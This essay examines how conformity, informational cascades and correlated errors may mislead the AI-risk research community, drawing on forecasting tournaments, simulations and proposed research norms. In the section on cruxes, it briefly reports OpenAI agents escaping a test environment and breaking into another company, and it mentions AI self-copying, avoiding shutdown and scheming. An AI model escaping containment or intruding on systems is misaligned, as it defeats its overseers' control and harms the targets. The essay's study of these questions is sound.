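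## When conformity leads a research community into error

A critic may lose very little by keeping quiet, but the community may lose more because nobody else learns what the critic knew. Economists and philosophers have built simple models of how these losses add up, and some of the community's forecasts are now old enough to check.

### Fifty-nine people who count as three

Correlated errors limit how much a like-minded group can learn by averaging its members' estimates. If the correlation between any two people's errors is *r*, averaging *n* estimates is equivalent to averaging *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With *r* at 0.3, the 59 people who answered the Summit on Existential Security's survey are equivalent to 59 / 18.4, or about 3.21, independent judges. Another 59 people like them would raise the total to only 3.27, and no number of additional people could raise it above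 1/*r*, or about 3.33.

One equally well-informed outsider whose errors are unrelated to the community's adds as much as a full independent judge, but only if the outsider's estimate gets about a quarter of the weight in the final average. In a simple average of 60 people, it gets a sixtieth, and most of the benefit disappears.

The relevant correlation is between people's errors, not their opinions. If 59 astronomers all expect an eclipse on the same day, we don't count them as only three independent astronomers just because they agree. The correlation of 0.3 is only an illustration.

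### How honest people follow a wrong lead

A group can also go wrong when everyone is honest, sensible and unafraid. In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch analysed informational cascades, in which people sensibly copy those who went before them and stop using their own knowledge.

Suppose 59 researchers announce one at a time whether a line of research is promising. Each has private evidence that points the right way 70% of the time, and hears the earlier verdicts but not the reasons for them.

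The first researcher goes by her own evidence. The second repeats her verdict if his evidence agrees with it, and flips a coin if it conflicts, because the two pieces of evidence cancel out. If the first two verdicts match, the third researcher should give the same one even if her own evidence points the other way, because her evidence cancels out the first verdict but not the second as well. Everyone after her is in the same position, so the group learns nothing from the last 57 people. If the first two verdicts differ, they cancel out and the process starts again with the third researcher.

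The first two researchers are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 × ½, which is 59.5%. They are both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 × ½, which is 19.5%. The rest of the time they split. So the group eventually settles on the wrong answer in 19.5 / (19.5 + 59.5) of cases, or about 25%.

One researcher working alone would be wrong 30% of the time, so adding the other 58 has hardly reduced the error. If three researchers voted without consulting each other, the majority would be wrong only 22% of the time. If all 59 did so, the majority would be wrong about 0.06% of the time.

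The result depends on people seeing each other's verdicts but not the evidence behind them. If each researcher also published her evidence, the group would do as well as the 59 independent voters. Members of this community publish long explanations of their views, such as Ajeya Cotra's report on when transformative AI would arrive, which anyone could read. A cascade is more likely among people who know only that Cotra, or someone else they respect, has chosen a date.

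### When scientists also want to fit in

Sharing evidence doesn't protect a research community from error if its members also care about doing what their colleagues do. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2018) illustrates this with a case from the 1720s. Lady Mary Wortley Montagu had seen people in Turkey protect themselves from smallpox by putting pus from an infection into a small scratch. Her physician, Charles Maitland, had overseen the procedure on her son and knew that it worked, but he still hesitated to perform it in front of other English doctors.

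In their computer model, each scientist repeatedly chooses between two methods. Method A succeeds 50% of the time and method B succeeds slightly more often, in the main example 55%. Nobody knows this at the start. In each round the scientists try the method they prefer, see their own results and those of their network neighbours, and correctly update their beliefs. But each one chooses by adding two things together:

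expected payoff of A = *k*(*a* − *b*) + believed success rate of A

Here *a* is the number of neighbours who used A in the last round, *b* is the number who used B, and *k* is how much the scientist cares about fitting in. The payoff of B follows the same rule with *a* and *b* swapped.

If *k* is 0.1, a scientist with five neighbours, four of whom use A, gets a bonus of 0.3 for choosing A and a penalty of 0.3 for choosing B. She will switch to B only if she thinks it succeeds at least 60 percentage points more often, which is twelve times its real advantage. If *k* is 0.0005, a difference of 0.3 percentage points is enough.

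Weatherall and O'Connor ran the model thousands of times with groups of ten scientists connected at random. With *k* at 0.0005, the whole group ended up using the better method in 96% of runs. With *k* at 0.1, the whole group ended up using the better method in 55% of runs and the worse one in 44%, and the group split in the remaining 1%.

Scientists in the model can use one method while believing the other is better, as Maitland did. When *k* was 1, all ten used the same method in 99% of runs, but they all held the same belief in only about 16%. This harms the community's research because a scientist who privately prefers B but uses A produces no new results about B that might change her colleagues' minds. Similarly, if a researcher doubts that AI will seek power but works on the assumption that it will, the field loses the studies she would otherwise have done.

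Conformity does more damage when there are more theories to choose from. With *k* at 0.5, groups found the best of three methods 34% of the time, the best of four 25% and the best of five 19%, about the same as picking at random. Groups with no tendency to conform found the best of five more than 88% of the time. AI safety has many competing research programmes, so a result for two methods probably understates the danger.

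But people in the model resist conformity when one method is much better than the other. Lady Mary's campaign for inoculation succeeded during a smallpox outbreak, when a wrong choice could soon kill someone's child. Researchers who are wrong about extinction may not find out for decades, if ever, so the evidence is less likely to outweigh their colleagues' opinions.

### Who talks to whom

The shape of the network also matters. With *k* at 0.1, scientists arranged in a ring, each with two neighbours, settled on the better method 87% of the time. Adding one central scientist connected to everyone cut this to 57%. In a ring, a scientist on the boundary between two camps has one neighbour in each camp, so the social pressures cancel out and that scientist chooses based on the evidence. The central scientist is under pressure from everyone, and the resulting choice then influences the whole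 group.

The field's largest funder is a poor match for the central person in the model. That person has the most influence but is also under the most pressure to conform, whereas a large funder has a lot of influence and can ignore what most grantees think. Weatherall and O'Connor similarly note that their model leaves out people like Princess Caroline, who had her daughters inoculated and helped to change English opinion.

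Another simulation joined two tight groups by a single link. When the pressure to conform, *k*, was strong enough, the groups settled permanently on different methods in 25–50% of runs. The person who linked the group using the worse method to the other group could see results from both and learn which method was better, but she kept using the worse one because everyone else around her did. People who attend both AI safety and AI ethics conferences may be in a similar position.

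Too much communication can lead scientists into error even when none of them wants to fit in. The philosopher Kevin Zollman found that when everyone sees every result at once, an unlucky run of early results can lead the whole group to abandon the better method. In a sparser network, some people don't see those results for a while and keep testing the method, which gives it time to produce better ones. Zollman called this benefit "transient diversity". The effect also appears in Weatherall and O'Connor's simulations at very low values of *k*, but it is fairly small there.

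Zollman has also shown that conformity can help when people have their own evidence but can share only their opinions, because copying the majority is then a crude way of pooling what everyone knows. Weatherall and O'Connor think this benefit is real but mostly disappears once people can share data directly.

### What the models leave out

None of these models is about AI safety, and nobody has measured *k* for any real research community. A *k* of 0.1 doesn't correspond to a particular number of lost grants or cancelled invitations. Conformity made groups less accurate under almost every setting Weatherall and O'Connor tried, so they think that general finding is robust. They present most of their other results as things that could happen.

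Some of the model's assumptions probably make it too pessimistic about this community. Within each simulation, every scientist cares equally about fitting in, and none enjoys being different. Many effective altruists and rationalists do enjoy being different, and members of both groups sometimes admire contrarians. Cremer would reply that they admire contrarians mostly on peripheral questions. Real members also read outsiders' work and change jobs, whereas the simulated scientists never leave the network.

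Other assumptions make the simulation too optimistic. The simulated scientists can test their methods thousands of times and count the successes. Real researchers can do this with a technique for detecting lies in an AI model, but not with human extinction. Testing also can't settle whether to count a population of happy digital minds as a triumph.

We can use the models to explain how a community could go wrong, but to find out whether this one has, we need questions that its members answered before anyone knew the answer. The most obvious error that many of them shared was trusting FTX before it collapsed, but that was a misjudgement of a donor. The best records of their beliefs about technology come from forecasting.

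### The Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and 80 superforecasters, who had done very well at predicting events up to about two years ahead. They debated 59 questions, some about the next few years and some about the end of the century.

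*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a tournament in which participants first made forecasts alone, then argued in online groups made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. The organisers then merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and participants argued again before submitting new forecasts. They could win prize money for persuasive explanations and for correctly predicting what other participants would say. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the hope was that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead them to agree on good predictions.

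The experts and superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert ended with a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, meaning an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert put the chance that it would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%.

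Some of this gap may reflect who took part. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in existential risk. It would help to know how the experts who had never attended a meetup answered.

Wording may have affected the numbers too. When the institute surveyed the public, asking for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of a percentage lowered the typical estimate of extinction risk from 5% to about 1 in 15 million. An employee thought the wording would sway the participants less, since most experts already had an opinion and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Mild social pressure may also have played a part. One participant, who put the chance of extinction from AI at 22%, suspected that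 others had taken Toby Ord's published estimate of 10% as the "doomer" position and didn't want to seem crazier than that.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think participants looked for support for what they already believed, especially on questions about the distant future, whose answers would not be known soon. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was, much as the alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey overestimated how many colleagues expected AGI soon.

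The tournament is some evidence against the view that members of the existential-risk community agree mainly because they heard good arguments. Participants argued for four months and were offered money to persuade each other, yet almost nobody changed their mind. If argument is usually this weak, selection explains the agreement better. But the participants were mostly strangers typing comments under usernames, and several complained that the format was tiring and made real discussion difficult. A student who hasn't formed a view and talks to a friend over dinner may be much easier to persuade.

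### Scoring the forecasts

Counting each part of a question separately, the tournament had 172 questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute later scored the 38 whose answers were known. It reported in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* that both groups had underestimated AI progress, and that the superforecasters had underestimated it more.

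| What AI achieved | Probability experts gave it | Probability superforecasters gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

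If these four events were unrelated, we could multiply the ratios between the columns and conclude that the results favoured the experts' picture of AI by about 65 to 1. But all four happened largely because language models improved faster than expected. If we treat them as a single event of typical size, they favour the experts by only about 3 to 1. Predictions can be correlated, just as people's errors can, so a group that gets four related predictions right deserves much less credit than it would for four unrelated ones.

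The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram by 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. These were probably not the same experts who studied AI, but in both fields specialists expected faster progress than generalists did, and their forecasts were more accurate only for AI.

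Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did no better than two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend would continue. The median forecast was more accurate than the typical individual's by about one standard deviation, so people's errors can't have been perfectly correlated.

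The researchers had hoped to learn whose fears of existential catastrophe to trust. They found almost no correlation between how accurate people's short-run forecasts were and how likely they thought such a catastrophe was.

### Almost everyone was too slow

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, looked at a wider set of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

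He included his own mistakes. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had also given AI a 7% chance of solving a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems by December 2027, and it seems to have solved one in September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for a result of this kind was about 2054.

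Some forecasters did better. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues that many people thought absurdly fast, was among the most accurate forecasts. Todd says events have moved 70–90% as quickly as it described. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares survey predictions of benchmark scores for the end of 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Respondents missed badly only on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where they expected 62% and AI scored 82%. Most forecasters, including Todd, also expected no large effect on jobs or output by now, and he finds there hasn't been one.

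Members of the community mostly predicted too little AI progress. If pressure to share a worldview had led them to exaggerate AI, they should have predicted too much. The mainstream researchers who had called their worries fringe were further off. This is a success for the community and an embarrassment for critics who attributed its expectations to science fiction. If conformity did damage in any group here, it may have been among academics, where a student worried about AI could once expect to be laughed at.

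But we can't infer much about how a group reached an answer from the fact that it was correct. Even the strongly conformist groups in Weatherall and O'Connor's model got the right answer more than half the time. Todd is also a prominent member of the community he is partly assessing, although he was hard on himself and most of his examples are easy to check.

### Fast AI and dangerous AI

Being right about the speed of AI doesn't necessarily make someone right about extinction. In April and May 2023, in a follow-up to the tournament, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks trying to work out why they disagreed about its risks. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that both groups expected powerful AI. The median sceptic put the chance of AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields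 by 2100 at 90%, and the median worried participant put it at 88%.

But by the end the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. If such a catastrophe requires powerful AI, dividing each estimate by the chance that powerful AI arrives gives about 23% for the worried group and about 0.13% for the sceptics. So even if the sceptics had been certain that powerful AI would arrive, their estimate would have risen by about a hundredth of a percentage point.

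They disagreed about what happens next. The worried group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others, as humans were for large mammals on most continents. The sceptics noted that the world usually changes slowly. They also thought that killing every human would be difficult even for a very capable machine, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The worried group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

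The progress of the past few years is a good reason for sceptics to raise their estimates of extinction risk, though it doesn't establish by how much. A person who expects four centuries between powerful AI and AI in charge should probably reconsider after the last two years, and faster progress leaves less time to make systems safe. In the original tournament, superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction risk, to about 1%, when asked to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. That was still well below the estimate AI experts had given without that assumption.

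Forecasting accuracy also can't settle the ethical dispute. Rosenberg and colleagues counted only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years as an existential catastrophe. Under that definition, a permanent machine takeover that kept ten billion people comfortable would not count. It might well count under Bostrom's definition, and many people unfamiliar with his work might also consider it a catastrophe. Forecasters must first choose a definition, and accurate forecasts don't support the values behind that choice. Cremer and Kemp's objection to the techno-utopian approach was largely about those values, so someone could accept every benchmark result above and still agree with them.

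### Keeping errors apart

The easiest remedy is for people to write down their opinions before hearing anyone else's. In the cascade example, suppose the first eleven researchers give their verdicts privately and everyone else then follows their majority. The chance that the group settles on the wrong answer falls from 25% to about 8%, although 48 people still only copy. The Persuasion Tournament began with private forecasts, and an organisation could do the same before a strategy meeting or a grant decision. People should also give their evidence along with their conclusions, since a cascade depends on people not seeing the evidence behind each other's conclusions.

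Another remedy is to let some people follow their own judgement whatever the majority thinks. Weatherall and O'Connor tested this by making the scientists in their model occasionally ignore their colleagues and use the method they privately preferred. A little of this made hardly any difference, but with more of it, groups increasingly found the truth, because results about the unpopular method kept appearing. In a fully connected group, a strong wish to conform could then improve decisions, because it stopped everyone from settling too early. This suggests that a single grant to a sceptic won't achieve much, and that funders would do better to support several dissenters for long enough to produce results.

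Zollman's work suggests keeping some research groups apart for a while. A funder could pay two teams to study whether AI systems scheme against their makers and ask them not to compare notes for six months. Each team would repeat some of the other's mistakes, and people who expect AGI by 2033 may feel they can't spare the time.

Adversarial collaboration instead has opponents design a study together. The 2023 project was one, and it mostly failed to produce agreement. The sceptics' estimate moved from 0.10% to 0.12% and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said it was because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI more seriously, not because of anything the sceptics said. Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain this, since the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. Each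 side could also summarise the other's case well.

The exercise was more useful for finding out what might change people's minds. The participants looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would shift both groups' views. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to shrink the gap between the groups from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, only about 5%. But the sceptics had said that demonstrations would persuade them more than theory. Since then, OpenAI's agents have escaped a test environment and broken into another company, so this would be a good time to ask the same 22 people again.

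Another informative crux was whether a participant's own *peers* would change their minds. This might reflect the deference and conformity that critics complain about, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that people would take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of important new evidence. That is reasonable for one person, but if everyone waits for their peers to change their minds, the group will respond slowly to evidence that each member has already seen. The worried participants came through Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and the wider effective altruism community, so they probably had many peers in common.

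Outsiders can map a disagreement without bringing the two sides together. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to break down arguments made on Lex Fridman's podcast. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI, 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic, with the rest neutral. The two sides differed mainly over what would happen and what would cause it, which further evidence could in principle settle. They seldom disagreed about present facts.

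The method finds the premises on which speakers conflict, so it will miss a mistake that both sides share. Speakers also left over 40% of their value judgements unstated, apparently because they thought them obvious. If techno-optimists and safety researchers both assume that humanity ought to spread through space, comparing their arguments won't reveal that assumption, so someone has to bring in a person who doesn't share it.

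In July 2026, Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University proposed a more formal remedy in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, a code of eight principles. Researchers would register their hypotheses in advance, report failures and conflicts of interest, and match the strength of each claim to the evidence. Any major safety claim would need at least one independent, hostile replication, in which another team tries to refute the claim. Journals would publish the critics' reports alongside the paper, and people who found flaws would get credit.

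Navaie checked ten alignment papers in a pilot study. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none of the ten cited an independent replication or outside audit of its main claim. The sample is tiny, and Navaie assessed every paper alone. Even so, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers with independent verification is about 28%. In a field where many people share funders and former employers, checks by a second team with no stake in the result would be very useful.

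The code would also require researchers who withheld dangerous information to list what they had left out, explain why, describe how a qualified person could get access, and say when they would reconsider. A critic who is told "you would change your mind if you knew the details" would then at least know which details to ask for.

Navaie admits that the first to adopt the code will be at a disadvantage, since replication is slow and rivals can publish without it. The code may also be lopsided. Navaie wants reviewers to treat every claim that a system is safe as though it were false, which makes sense if one mistake could kill everyone. But a community that expects catastrophe is more likely to be too easy on claims of danger, which is what worried the researchers who compared studies of scheming to the old ape-language experiments. A hostile replication should be as welcome for a paper that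 finds an AI system scheming as for one that finds it harmless.
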